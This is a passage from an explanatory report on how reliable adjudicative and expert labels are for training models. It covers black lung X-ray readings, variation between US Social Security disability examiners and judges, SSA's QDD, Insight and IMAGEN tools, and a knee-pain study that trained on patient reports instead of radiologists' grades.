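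The error occurs because the model cannot represent a shared mistake. If two readers with 60% sensitivity erred independently, they would disagree on about 24 of the 50 diseased films. The employer's readers never disagree, and the model can account for this only by estimating that both are perfect. Its estimates then reproduce the three groups of 30, 20 and 50 films exactly, so checking its fit to the readings would reveal no problem, and adding more films of the same kind would not correct the error.

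The error could as easily favour claimants. If two readers for asbestos plaintiffs called the same films of healthy lungs positive, the model could count their shared false positives as true cases and score a more accurate defence reader as missing disease.

### Blinded readers, balanced panels and lung tissue

In a *blinded* reading, the physician doesn't know which side requested it, what the worker's exposure was or what other readers said. For contested claims, CDC recommends blinding together with random selection from the largest available pool of B readers. Without random selection, lawyers could still pick a physician whose habits they know. CDC also suggests mixing in films that experts have already classified, without identifying them, to detect readers who find too much or too little disease.

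CDC's procedure fixes the number of readers in advance. Two read the film, and if their grades fall on opposite sides of the 1/0 threshold, a third reads it and the middle grade becomes the result. This prevents either side from ordering readings until it gets one it likes. The procedure treats miners and employers alike, but borderline films remain uncertain. If half of all B readers would call a film positive, the procedure gives a positive result half the time, so two miners with identical films may get different results. A developer should keep the individual grades to show this uncertainty.

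Both sides have some reason to accept this arrangement. Employers would face fewer claims based on readers known for finding disease, and miners would no longer have to answer several readings bought by a company with more money. H. Lane Young II, a lawyer who defended asbestos cases, told AuntMinnie that he favoured blind readings by court-appointed radiologists, with a fund that both sides would pay into. Friedman and colleagues propose that the Department of Labor arrange all readings and pay a flat fee for them. Each side would, however, give up control over its own expert evidence. Attfield and Petsonk also warn that elaborate procedures can be expensive and unfair.

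Another option is a balanced panel, with equal numbers of readers from each side. This stops either side from outvoting the other, but it doesn't make a latent-truth model reliable. Suppose the miner in the example gets a second reader who always agrees with the first. The model's best fit now classifies all 20 disputed films as diseased, which is right for 15 of them. It does so because there are fewer undisputed positive films (30) than undisputed negative ones (50). If those two numbers were reversed, the model would classify the same 20 films as healthy. The balanced panel does at least make the problem detectable, because the new estimates imply that the employer's two readers should disagree with each other on about 24 films, and they disagree on none.

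Friedman and colleagues also have practical objections to expert panels. Panels whose members represent different interests often come under political pressure and reach split decisions, and an administration can leave seats empty to get the result it wants.

Better procedures cannot correct a mistake that most B readers share. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the X-ray, such as lung tissue. For knee X-rays, researchers have tried patients' own reports of pain. Attfield and Petsonk write that no gold standard exists for classifying chest films in any setting, but they also cite research in which ILO grades correlated with dust exposure, the dust and damage found in the lungs, and mortality. The grades therefore contain information about disease. Attfield and Petsonk also note that workers can have important lung disease despite a negative film, a problem that closer agreement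 among readers could not correct.

Tissue would be most useful for the disputed films. If pathologists could examine tissue for eight of the 20 in the example, chosen at random, they would find disease in about six, and the developer would learn that the miner's reader was usually right about the disputed films. But nobody would take a biopsy just to label a film, so most tissue would come from autopsies or from patients who needed a biopsy for other reasons. These people may be sicker or older than other claimants, so the labels would again be selective. The pathologists would also need to be blinded, because lawyers can choose them as easily as they choose B readers. Tissue can show that a miner had dust disease, but the federal program pays only for total disability, and physicians disagree about that too.

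## US Social Security disability claims: outcomes that depend on who decides

The outcome of a US Social Security disability claim depends partly on which examiner decides it. Applicants cannot choose their examiner, whereas each side in a black lung claim can pick a reader whose habits it knows. A computer usually sends the claim to the next available examiner. Because this assignment is close to random, researchers can measure how much the choice of examiner affects the outcome.

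The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two disability programs. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who have worked and paid payroll tax for long enough, and Supplemental Security Income pays people with very low income and few assets. To qualify for either, an applicant must have a medical condition that prevents "substantial gainful activity" and is likely to last at least a year or end in death. The SSA defines such activity using a monthly earnings limit, which was $1,220 in 2019 for people who are not blind.

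### Five steps and five levels

Adjudicators ask five questions in order and stop as soon as an answer settles the claim.

| Step | Question | Answer that settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the applicant earn more than the limit? | Yes: denied |
| 2 | Is the condition severe and long-lasting? | No: denied |
| 3 | Does it match one of about 200 listed conditions? | Yes: allowed |
| 4 | Can the applicant still do a past job? | Yes: denied |
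| 5 | Can the applicant do any other job in the national economy? | Yes: denied; no: allowed |

At step five, a grid of rules combines the applicant's remaining capacity with age, education and work experience. French and Song note in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (2012) that the agency would often deny an applicant aged 54 but allow the same person at 55. Two people with identical medical files can therefore correctly receive opposite labels.

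A claim can pass through five levels. An examiner in a state office makes the first decision. Examiners have no medical training but can consult a physician or psychologist. An applicant who loses can usually ask the same office to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides the claim afresh and can consider new evidence. After that, the applicant can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

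*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2012) reports that in 2006 a first decision took 131 days on average, while claims that reached a judge took 811 days in total. In the paper's data, about a third of applicants won benefits at the first level, and just under two thirds had won them within six years.

### Examiners who take the next claim in line

*How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004) reports that state offices allowed 65% of disability insurance claims in New Hampshire in 2000, but only 31% in Texas. Benitez-Silva et al. doubt that differences between applicants explain all of this gap, but the rates alone cannot rule that out, since New Hampshire's applicants may have been sicker.

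If an office assigns claims at random, each examiner receives roughly the same mix of ages, diagnoses and severity after a few hundred claims. The mix is also similar in ways that no database records, such as how convincing the medical notes are. Any large difference in allowance rates within the office must then come from the examiners rather than from their claims.

Maestas and colleagues interviewed managers at 12 offices to check how closely offices follow this pattern. The managers described the system in terms such as "round robin" and "next in line". The two main exceptions were that offices sometimes sent claims involving terminal illness to specialists, and that some gave new examiners particular types of condition as part of their training. The researchers could adjust for both. Once they had adjusted for the type of condition, adding the applicant's age, past earnings and other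 characteristics barely changed their results, as one would expect if assignment was otherwise random.

The data covered 2.1 million claims from 2005 and 2006, decided by about 8,700 examiners. Examiners allowed 36% of claims on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One applicant in a hundred had an examiner who allowed fewer than 17% of their other claims, and one in a hundred had an examiner who allowed more than 64%. Comparing examiners with colleagues in the same office and adjusting for the mix of claims reduced the standard deviation to 6 points.

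Luck accounts for some of those 6 points. If every examiner decided 250 claims, about the average number, and allowed each with a probability of 36%, their allowance rates would still have a standard deviation of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 250), or 3 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of √(36 − 9) = 5.2 points, so most of the spread is not due to luck.

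Appeals undo much of the difference. Maestas and colleagues found that an examiner who was 10 points more lenient raised an applicant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by only 2.3 points. Extending that relationship from an examiner who allows nobody to one who allows everybody gives three groups:

- 57% of applicants would eventually receive benefits whichever examiner they had.
- 20% would never receive them.
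- 23% would receive them with some examiners and not with others.

The 23% describes the full range of possible strictness, but most examiners are close to their office's average, so moving every applicant to an average examiner in the same office would change only about 2% of final outcomes. The researchers estimate that the first decision depends on the examiner for 60% of claims, which makes first decisions less stable training labels than final outcomes. But a final outcome may rest on evidence that arrived years after the original file, which creates the mismatch between input and label described in Anna Berg's case.

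The examiner also matters more for some conditions than for others. Final outcomes depended on the examiner for 32% of applicants with mental disorders and 16% of those with musculoskeletal conditions. A single accuracy score for a model across all conditions would not show this difference.

### Judges and the same borderline claimants

Judges receive appeals in rotation too. The oldest claim in the office goes to the judge who most recently finished one, and French and Song report that this judge decided the claim in 96% of cases. In their study, which used data from the 1990s, judges allowed 59% of claims. French and Song found large differences between judges' allowance rates that were unrelated to claimants' health or earning potential. A later report, the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025),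 says these rates have historically ranged from 10% to 90%. It adds that SSA has since made judges more consistent, partly by analysing their decisions, though differences remain.

Half of the people whom judges denied benefits were receiving them within five years, and more than 60% within ten, after further appeals or new applications. Borderline claimants assigned to strict judges were slightly more likely to win later than those assigned to lenient ones, so French and Song conclude that strict judges delay benefits more than they prevent them. A developer who treated a judge's denial as the final answer would mislabel many people who later qualified, although some of them may have become sicker in the meantime.

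Allowance rates measure strictness, but they do not show whether two examiners would allow the same claims. Two examiners who each allow 36 of the same 100 claims have identical rates, even if they allow none of the same claims. Maestas and colleagues assume that a lenient examiner would allow every claim that a strict one would. They acknowledge that only a well-designed audit could test this assumption directly. The Swiss psychiatrists in the RELY studies often disagreed about which claimants were most disabled. If examiners do too, differences in their allowance rates understate how much a claim's outcome depends on the examiner.

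The later employment of borderline applicants gives mixed evidence on whether adjudicators rank claimants alike and differ only in threshold. If they do, a strict adjudicator's borderline claimants should be sicker than a lenient one's, and benefits should have less effect on whether the sicker group works. Maestas and colleagues found this pattern, with benefits reducing employment by 50 percentage points among the least severely impaired borderline applicants and having no effect among the most severely impaired. French and Song, however, found similar effects for the borderline claimants of strict and lenient judges. That could mean judges disagree about who is most disabled, or that claimants who reach a hearing are too alike for severity to make much difference.

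### Why random assignment cannot pick the right examiner

Suppose two examiners receive equivalent claims, and one allows 30% while the other allows 42%. At least one of these rates is wrong, but the correct rate could be 30%, 42%, something in between, or even 80%. Maestas and colleagues make this point about their own results. A decision that another examiner would have made differently is not necessarily wrong.

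Employment records provide some outside evidence. If they had never received benefits, borderline applicants would have been 28 percentage points more likely to be working two years after the first decision, and 19 points more likely to be earning more than the legal limit. A strict examiner could argue that the law does not intend benefits for those 19 in 100, while a lenient examiner could argue that most borderline applicants did not show they could earn that much even without benefits. The records don't settle which examiner is right, because a person who isn't working may be unable to work, unable to find a job, or staying out of work to protect an appeal.

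The legal standard also changes over time. Nationally, the agency allowed 29% of claims in 1982 and 52% in 1998, and Benitez-Silva and colleagues attribute such swings largely to politics. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) found that receiving benefits reduced the earnings of borderline claimants at hearings by 12–15% less than French and Song had found for the 1990s. They argue that reforms had made the standard stricter, so later borderline claimants were less able to work. A training set that pooled labels from both periods would mix two standards.

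### Checking decisions against expert teams and applicants

To estimate error rates, researchers need a reference standard other than the agency's decision. Benitez-Silva and colleagues describe an early study, published in 1969, in which Nagi sent teams of five experts to examine 2,454 applicants at home. Each team had a physician, a psychologist, a social worker, an occupational therapist and a vocational counsellor, and reached a joint decision without knowing SSA's.

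| Team's decision | SSA awarded | SSA denied |
|---|---|---|
| Can work | 291 | 492 |
| Cannot work | 1,219 | 452 |

The teams and SSA agreed on 70% of applicants, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.34. The error rate for denials in the table depends on the denominator. The teams thought that 452 of the 944 denied applicants could not work, so by their judgment 48% of denials were wrong. They considered 1,671 applicants unable to work in total, so SSA denied 27% of the people they considered disabled.

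SSA's own audit of decisions, published in 1971, found that 22.5% of denials should have been awards, less than half of Nagi's figure. The auditors worked for the agency, and Benitez-Silva and colleagues question their objectivity. But Nagi's teams were slightly more lenient than SSA overall, and their joint judgment was still an opinion.

Benitez-Silva and colleagues used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. For people who applied between 1992 and 1996, they compared SSA's final decision with whether the applicant told interviewers that a health condition prevented them from doing any work. They estimated that about 20% of successful applicants were not disabled and about 60% of unsuccessful applicants were.

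Both figures depend on assumptions about how truthful and accurate the applicants' answers are. The researchers use a form of latent-truth model, which treats the agency's decision and the applicant's answer as imperfect but unbiased measures of an unobserved truth. They argue that people answer honestly when a survey guarantees confidentiality. Their main estimate assumes that the two measures are equally accurate. When they assumed that SSA's decision was much more accurate, the error rates fell to 16% and 52%, which are still high.

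They also proposed a statistical rule that would award benefits whenever objective health indicators made disability sufficiently likely, and estimated that it would make fewer errors than SSA. But they measured those errors against the same estimate of "true" disability, so an adjudicator who distrusts applicants' accounts has little reason to accept the comparison.

### Women whom examiners judge able to work

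In *Disability Insurance*, Low and Pistaferri (2019, revised 2024) improved on the earlier survey study by linking the survey to SSA's records of applications. They studied 1,605 applications from people interviewed around the time they applied. They classified as work-disabled those applicants who reported a health problem that prevented them from working at all and was not temporary.

Examiners rejected 42% of the work-disabled men and 60% of the work-disabled women at the first decision. After adjusting for differences in age, occupation and health, Low and Pistaferri found that work-disabled women were still 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than work-disabled men (95% confidence interval about 4 to 21).

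The gap came from steps four and five, where women were 14.1 points more likely to be denied. The difference at the medical steps was 3.2 points and could easily be chance. Examiners accepted that the women had serious conditions but judged them more able to work than similar men. This fits the Swiss evidence that judgments about capacity are unreliable, but here the disagreement runs in one direction, against women.

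Rejected women who reported a work disability were less likely to work afterwards than the corresponding men, even though the two groups had similar employment rates in the years before the disability. This is evidence against the objection that women may describe themselves as disabled at a lower level of impairment, because the women would then have been healthier than the men and more likely to work. Low and Pistaferri also used a survey module in which people rated the work limitations of invented characters with randomly assigned genders. In their model, most of the gap arises because examiners treat the wrongful rejection of a woman as less serious. The same results would follow if examiners mistakenly believed that women keep more capacity for work.

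The size of the gap is uncertain. *Disparities by Race and Gender in SS(D)I Applications and Awards*, which also combines SSA records with this survey, warns that estimates of disparities from a common regression method depend on which factors researchers adjust for. The survey mostly covers people over 50, so the gap among younger applicants could differ.

### How noise in self-reports inflates the error rate

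Even honest answers contain mistakes, and these make the agency look worse. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants truly cannot work. Examiners deny 30% of them and 80% of the other 500. Now suppose one in ten applicants in each group misreports, so that 450 people who can't work and 50 who can tell the survey that they are disabled. The researcher, who sees only the reports, calculates:

apparent rejection rate = (0.30 × 450 + 0.80 × 50) / 500 = 35%.

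The true rate is 30%. The estimate is too high because it includes 50 people who can work, most of whom the examiners rightly denied.

If men and women misreport equally often, the errors do not create a gender gap. But if three in ten women and one in ten men misreport, the apparent rate for women rises to (0.30 × 350 + 0.80 × 150) / 500 = 45%, compared with 35% for men, even though examiners treat both the same. Low and Pistaferri therefore included reporting errors and differences in reporting thresholds in their model. They concluded that noise exaggerates the error rates but does not explain the gender gap.

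SSA could fairly object that the survey question isn't its legal test. Someone who works a few paid hours a week can qualify for benefits but may tell an interviewer that their condition doesn't prevent all work. When Low and Pistaferri counted everyone whose health limited their work at all as disabled, 83% of applicants met the definition, compared with 48% under the stricter one.

### Appeals and selective labels

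As in Korea, appeals give some claims a second official answer. The figures from Maestas and colleagues show which claims get one. Of every 100 applicants, roughly:

| First decision | What happened next | Applicants | Did a judge or later application test the denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | No reason to appeal | 33 | Not applicable |
| Denied | Allowed on appeal or after reapplying | 32 | Yes |
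| Denied | Appealed to a judge and lost | 11 | Yes |
| Denied | No appeal to a judge seen | 24 | No |

This is a clear case of selective labels, because almost all the second decisions concern people whom the agency denied and who persisted with their claims. Using these decisions to correct labels would change 32 denials to allowances and leave all 33 first-level allowances untested.

Later decisions would have overturned 48% of first denials (32 of 67) if none of the people in the 24 missing denials would have won, and 84% (56 of 67) if all of them would have. Employment data suggest that the true figure is closer to 48%. Three years after the first decision, about 40% of those who appealed and lost were working, compared with around half of everyone whose claim finally failed. People who did not appeal therefore seem healthier on average, but Maestas and colleagues note that some may have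 dropped out because no lawyer would take their case.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first examiner was wrong. Benitez-Silva and colleagues cite figures for the 1990s in which state offices allowed 11% of back claims and judges allowed 75% of those that reached them. The judges saw a selected group of claims, often with new evidence and after a long wait in which the claimant's back could have got worse. They also consulted independent medical experts in only 8% of the cases they allowed, so some reversals could have been mistakes.

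Official quality checks can have the same problem. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found that SSA's review of judges' decisions left out cases under appeal. GAO did not find that this had greatly distorted the 1997–2000 sample, but warned that systematically leaving out such cases could make later samples unrepresentative.

Work outcomes are also observed selectively, because nobody can see whether an applicant who received benefits would have worked without them. Randomly assigning applicants to examiners partly solves this problem. A strict examiner denies some applicants whom a lenient one would have allowed, and their later employment can be used to estimate the missing outcome for similar applicants who received benefits. This works only for applicants on whom examiners would disagree. For the 57% who would eventually receive benefits whichever examiner they had, there is no comparable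 group without benefits, a limit that De-Arteaga and colleagues identified.

Adjudicators could decide randomly chosen files again without seeing the first decision, as suggested for Korea's committees. This would fill the gaps if the files included both allowances and denials that claimants did not appeal, but it would not establish which adjudicators were right.

### Quick Disability Determinations

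SSA has used a predictive model called Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) since 2007. It screens new applications for claims that examiners will very probably allow and for which they can get medical evidence quickly. Those claims go to the front of the queue. A model that predicts allowances has to learn from past decisions, so its labels are adjudicative.

Disagreement among examiners matters less for this purpose than for most others. Suppose the model correctly predicts that examiners will allow 95% of a certain type of claim. If strict examiners decide a quarter of those claims, they must allow at least 80% of them, even if the other examiners allow every claim they decide (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.95). So a very high prediction can be correct only where strict and lenient examiners mostly agree, though they could still be making the same mistake.

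SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to look for bias by race, ethnicity, sex, age and medical condition in the model's selection of claims for faster decisions. The study, which ended in the 2023 fiscal year, compared how often the model selected members of each group and then looked for explanations. According to the task force report, most of the selected claims involved cancer, and the model selected some groups, including Black and Hispanic applicants, less often than their numbers would suggest.

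These two findings may be connected. Suppose 10% of one group's applicants have cancer and 5% of another's do. A model that selects 60% of the cancer claims in each group, and no other claims, will speed up 6% of the first group's claims and 3% of the second's, even though it treats applicants with cancer equally. Whether to compare applicants with cancer or whole groups depends on why SSA chose conditions like cancer for faster decisions, and on whether a fast track for other conditions is possible.

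The study could not establish whether the differences reflected bias. SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* reports Abt's conclusion that the QDD process is not their source, because it starts from the completed application. This is reasonable for differences that already exist in the applications. For example, an applicant with poor access to doctors may have no clear diagnosis to enter. But a model can widen or narrow such differences, depending on the information it uses and the cut-off SSA chooses, so starting from the completed application does not rule out the model as a contributor. Abt gave SSA options for addressing the differences.

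### Insight checks drafts and IMAGEN finds evidence

The Insight software checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problem (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*). For example, it can compare an age rule cited in the draft with the claimant's recorded date of birth. It does not predict who will win. Staff reviewing appeals have used it since 2017, and hearing office staff since 2018.

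Some of Insight's checks are fixed rules, and others use machine learning trained on past hearing decisions. Staff with legal expertise labelled training data for SSA's tools, which is a different task from recording who won. Trained lawyers can usually agree on whether a draft cites the wrong age rule. In SSA's internal studies, Insight is associated with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues write that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

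Insight's main limitation is that it was designed to correct errors in applying the rules and cannot resolve a dispute about how much someone can lift or how long they can concentrate. If an examiner or judge habitually overestimates women's ability to do desk work, the draft decision can still cite every rule correctly and give a reason for each finding, so a policy check would flag nothing.

IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) is used earlier in the process. An applicant's medical records can run to more than 1,000 pages, and by one estimate half the content repeats earlier notes. IMAGEN searches and organises these records so that examiners can find the important evidence. Some state examiners use it for new claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people who already receive benefits.

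Experts disagree far less when they label evidence in a claim file than when they decide the claim. In a related project for SSA, Desmet and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health had experts mark descriptions of mobility, such as a patient walking 300 feet with a walker, in 400 physical therapy notes. Two people marked 200 of the notes, and their agreement was between 96% and 98% by a measure that combines missed and extra passages.

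Classifying the descriptions was harder. The researchers' models scored 88% at recognising when a note described someone as able to do something, but only 69% at recognising when it described someone as unable, mainly because the notes contained fewer examples of inability. If a tool with the same weakness highlighted evidence for disability examiners, it would be less reliable on the evidence that applicants most need them to see.

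### The same biased label in three uses

The harm from a biased label can vary widely with how the tool uses it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have claims that differ only in the applicant's sex, and none of them can work. Examiners allow 58% of the men and 45% of the women, close to the gap that Low and Pistaferri estimated. A model trained on these decisions will predict those two percentages if it is given each applicant's sex or can infer it from their work history.

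If examiners always follow recommendations based on a 50% cut-off, the agency allows every man and denies every woman. The gap in allowance rates grows from 13 percentage points to 100. Denied women can appeal, but some will give up, and the others may wait more than two years for a judge.

If the agency uses the same cut-off only to decide which claims to review first, examiners still allow 45% of the women. The women wait longer for a decision, which can be serious for someone with no income, but the model does not take away their benefits. How much longer they wait depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. Everyone could benefit if examiners spend it on the slower claims, which is why the National Academy of Social Insurance wants SSA to devote it to applicants with complicated claims or little medical evidence.

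The effect of using a model to flag errors depends on what counts as an error. A tool that checked drafts against the rules would leave the 13-point gap unchanged. A tool that flagged departures from past decisions would flag allowances for women more often than allowances for men, so it would send reviewers to decisions that were already correct. A tool that flagged likely wrongful denials could reduce the gap if it had better labels than the original decisions.

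Faster approvals cost the people who fund the programs money. French and Song estimate that a typical recipient's lifetime benefits are worth about $200,000. Nobody appeals a mistaken allowance, and in 2007 SSA ended payments to only 0.3% of recipients after a review found them medically able to work. If examiners approve fast-tracked claims with less scrutiny, the resulting mistakes are unlikely to appear in later records.

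SSA has also tried using predictions without influencing decisions. Its appeals office built a model to estimate the chance of an award from basic case data, and moved the likely awards up the queue. The office did not show adjudicators the predictions. This was wise, because the model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards when only 2.5% to 3% usually led to a fully favourable decision, so most of its recommendations to award would have been wrong. Glaze and colleagues report that the model was still useful for ordering the queue.

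### Decision support in 2026

SSA is now extending its tools from finding evidence to advising on decisions. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which finances technology projects at federal agencies, describes a $1.98 million project in *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The project began in October 2024 and was still active in 2026. SSA plans to extend IMAGEN and its national case processing system to flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision, supply information about occupations and give adjudicators feedback as they work.

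The information about occupations is likely to matter most at steps four and five, where Low and Pistaferri found the gender gap. Better job information could make those judgments more consistent, but they could be consistently wrong if the software learned from past findings about what women can do. TMF's description commits SSA to "responsible and ethical use" of AI but has no rule on whether the software may recommend a denial.

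The clearest official assurance that people make the decisions concerns Insight. Staff see a reminder in its interface that its alerts are only a starting point for their own analysis, and Insight doesn't decide any part of a claim or recommend a remedy. The task force, whose members included claimants' lawyers, disability advocates, union representatives and employees of Microsoft and the insurer Unum, proposes a similar limit for all of SSA's tools. It set out four principles: AI should not limit applicants' rights, people should make the decisions, SSA should prevent and reduce bias, and the tools should improve fairness. Under the first principle, AI must never be the ultimate authority for denying benefits.

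The task force recognises that this limit may not be enough. If IMAGEN highlights only evidence that supports an allowance, an examiner who sees no highlights may conclude that the claim is weak, even though the tool may have missed the evidence or the applicant may have been unable to afford a doctor. The software could therefore influence a denial without recommending one. Overworked staff may also accept its suggestions without much thought. SSA could test for these effects by hiding the highlights in a random sample of claims and comparing the allowance rate with that of other claims.

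In July 2026, Jay Ortis, SSA's chief of disability adjudication, reported in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* that first decisions were arriving 40 days sooner than in January 2025. Examiners were completing 13% more cases a week, and judges nearly 20% more a day. Ortis did not attribute the gains to AI or report whether decisions had become more consistent. Shorter waits help applicants, but the figures do not show whether an applicant's chances still depend as much on which examiner decides the claim.

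Doctors increasingly use software to draft their notes. If the software leaves out a patient's remark that she can no longer climb stairs, neither IMAGEN nor the examiner will find it in the file. In April 2026, SSA sponsored a National Academies workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security Disability Evaluations* (2026), partly to explore how the agency could recognise records that AI had written or altered.

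## Knee pain: training on the patient's report instead of the radiologist's grade

In the Korean, black lung and Social Security cases, a physician or an adjudicator supplied the label. A developer can also use the patient's own report as the label. In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much knee pain a person reported, then compared its predictions with radiologists' grades of the same images. SSA helped fund the work.

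### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of the joint, on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The grade depends on three features listed in *Knee-xRAI* (2026): a narrower space between the bones, bony spurs, and hardened bone beneath the cartilage. Grade 2 is the usual threshold for osteoarthritis. *ClinNet* (2026) notes that readers' grades vary most in the early stages, when the signs are faint.

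Several US insurers require an osteoarthritis grade of 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement, according to *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America.

But the grade is a poor guide to pain. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reports that some people had severe pain in grade 0 knees and others had no pain in grade 4 knees.

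### A gap between patients with the same grade

The 2021 study used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Participants rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). Black participants averaged 10.6 points worse than others, a large gap given the standard deviation of 16.2 points. They also had higher Kellgren-Lawrence grades, but the gap was still 9.7 points between people with the same grade.

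Researchers had usually attributed the remaining gap to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the grade might instead have missed physical damage, since its developers had worked with white British patients in the 1950s. Treatment depends on which explanation is right, because surgery and physical therapy address the knee while psychological support addresses stress.

Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020) had already found some evidence against a purely psychological explanation when they studied a similar gap between people with more and less education. Less educated people reported more pain at any given level of measured arthritis, and psychological measures such as life satisfaction and sense of control explained almost none of the difference.

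### Training the network on reported pain

The sample had 4,172 people and 36,369 observations, each covering one knee at one visit. The researchers trained and tuned the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. The network's only input was the X-ray. The researchers trained it to predict the pain score and, as a secondary task, the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded. The secondary task steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

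To measure how much of a gap each score explained, the researchers fitted a regression:

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity

Here *group* is 1 for Black participants and 0 for everyone else, and *severity* is either the radiologist's grade or the network's prediction. The size of *b* is the gap in pain that remains between the two groups when severity is equal. The researchers repeated the analysis for people with incomes below $50,000 and for people without a college degree.

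| Gap in pain by | No adjustment | Same radiologist's grade | Same network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 points | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 points | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for race were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. A network that copied the radiologists' grades perfectly would have explained the same 9% as the grades.

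The network was still poor at predicting any one person's pain. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. It could still explain 43% of the racial gap because that gap makes up only about 6% of the variation. With 16% of people in one group and a difference of 10.6 points between groups, the gap contributes a variance of 0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² = 15, out of a total of 16.2² = 262.

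### The diverse training set

The researchers then retrained the network without any Black participants. For comparison, they also trained it on five sets of the same size that kept the Black participants and left out randomly chosen others. The network trained without Black participants explained roughly 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. The networks trained on the diverse sets explained roughly 45% on average, or 4.9 times as much as the grade.

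Both the choice of label and the makeup of the training sample mattered. A model trained on pain reports from non-Black participants alone explained more than twice as much as the radiologist's grade did, and including Black participants roughly doubled that again. Removing all the lower-income or less educated participants had effects similar to removing Black participants.

### Information the grade left out

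Because the network's only input was the X-ray, its better predictions must have come from something in the image. The network ranked knees differently from the radiologist, and its advantage did not come just from having a continuous score where the grade has only five levels. The researchers tested this by sorting the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. These coarser scores still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain, and they matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time.

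Adjusting for all 19 features that radiologists record did not weaken the relationship between the network's score and pain, so the network was not just reweighting those features.

This is good evidence that the expert grade omits information about pain, but it is harder to tell whether that information is damage that causes the pain. An X-ray can also show things that merely accompany pain, including body weight and the equipment of a particular clinic. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same type on images from the same project and found that it could identify the clinic with over 95% accuracy. Patients and outcomes differed between clinics, so a network could partly predict an outcome by recognising where the X-ray came from.

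The 2021 study partly addressed this. The researchers trained the network on four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. A network gains little from recognising clinics if the test clinic is new to it. On average it explained 31% of the racial gap, less than the original 43% but well above the 7% for the radiologist's grade. The network also kept most of its predictive power after the researchers adjusted for body mass index, age, site and several other factors.

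In the regression, the network's scores account for part of the racial gap in pain because they are worse, on average, for Black participants' knees. Those worse scores could reflect more damage, or a harmless feature that is more common in Black participants and that the network has learned to associate with pain. The researchers showed that the score predicted pain better than the grade did even among Black participants alone, so the network isn't only guessing race. But this doesn't establish how much of the 43% comes from damage.

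For the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, radiologists' scores for cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow damage explained only 2% of the racial gap, while the network's predictions from X-rays explained 52%. Either the network detected damage that these MRI scores miss, or some of what it detected wasn't damage. The researchers said they could not determine which features of the knee it used.

Some accounts of the study go further than its results. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described the project as an attempt to answer "definitively" whether causes outside the knee were responsible. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* credits the network with eliminating racial disparities in X-ray assessment. But 6.1 of the 10.6 points remained unexplained and could come from stress, damage invisible on an X-ray, or differences in how people use a pain scale. Kelli Allen, a rheumatology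 professor quoted in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, said that X-rays "are never going to map on perfectly with the pain experience".

### Follow-up work from 2022 to 2026

Hill and colleagues came closest to repeating the study. They trained networks on about 53,000 images, cropped to a single knee partly to keep the networks from learning marks specific to a clinic. The networks' predictions accounted for 14% of the variation in pain, close to the earlier 16%. But the data came from the same research project, so this isn't an independent replication, and they didn't test whether the predictions explained the racial gap.

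They also looked at knees where the grade and the pain disagreed. Of 3,668 grade 0 knees in the test set, 710 were painful, and the network flagged 404 of these. They did not report how many painless grade 0 knees it also flagged, so we can't tell how well it separated the two groups. Across all grades, at a slightly different pain cut-off, it wrongly flagged 39% of the less painful knees.

The network did much worse on severe pain, which matters most for disability claims. Only 472 of 10,699 observations had severe pain (a score below 50), and the network identified four of them. Its accuracy was 95.5%, slightly below the 95.6% it would have scored by never predicting severe pain. Hill and colleagues expect that more examples of severe pain and more detailed images, such as MRI, would improve the predictions.

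Many studies in this field depend on one project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. *Use of machine learning in osteoarthritis research*, a review of 46 papers found in a 2021 search, reports that 46% used the project's data and only 7% tested their models on outside data.

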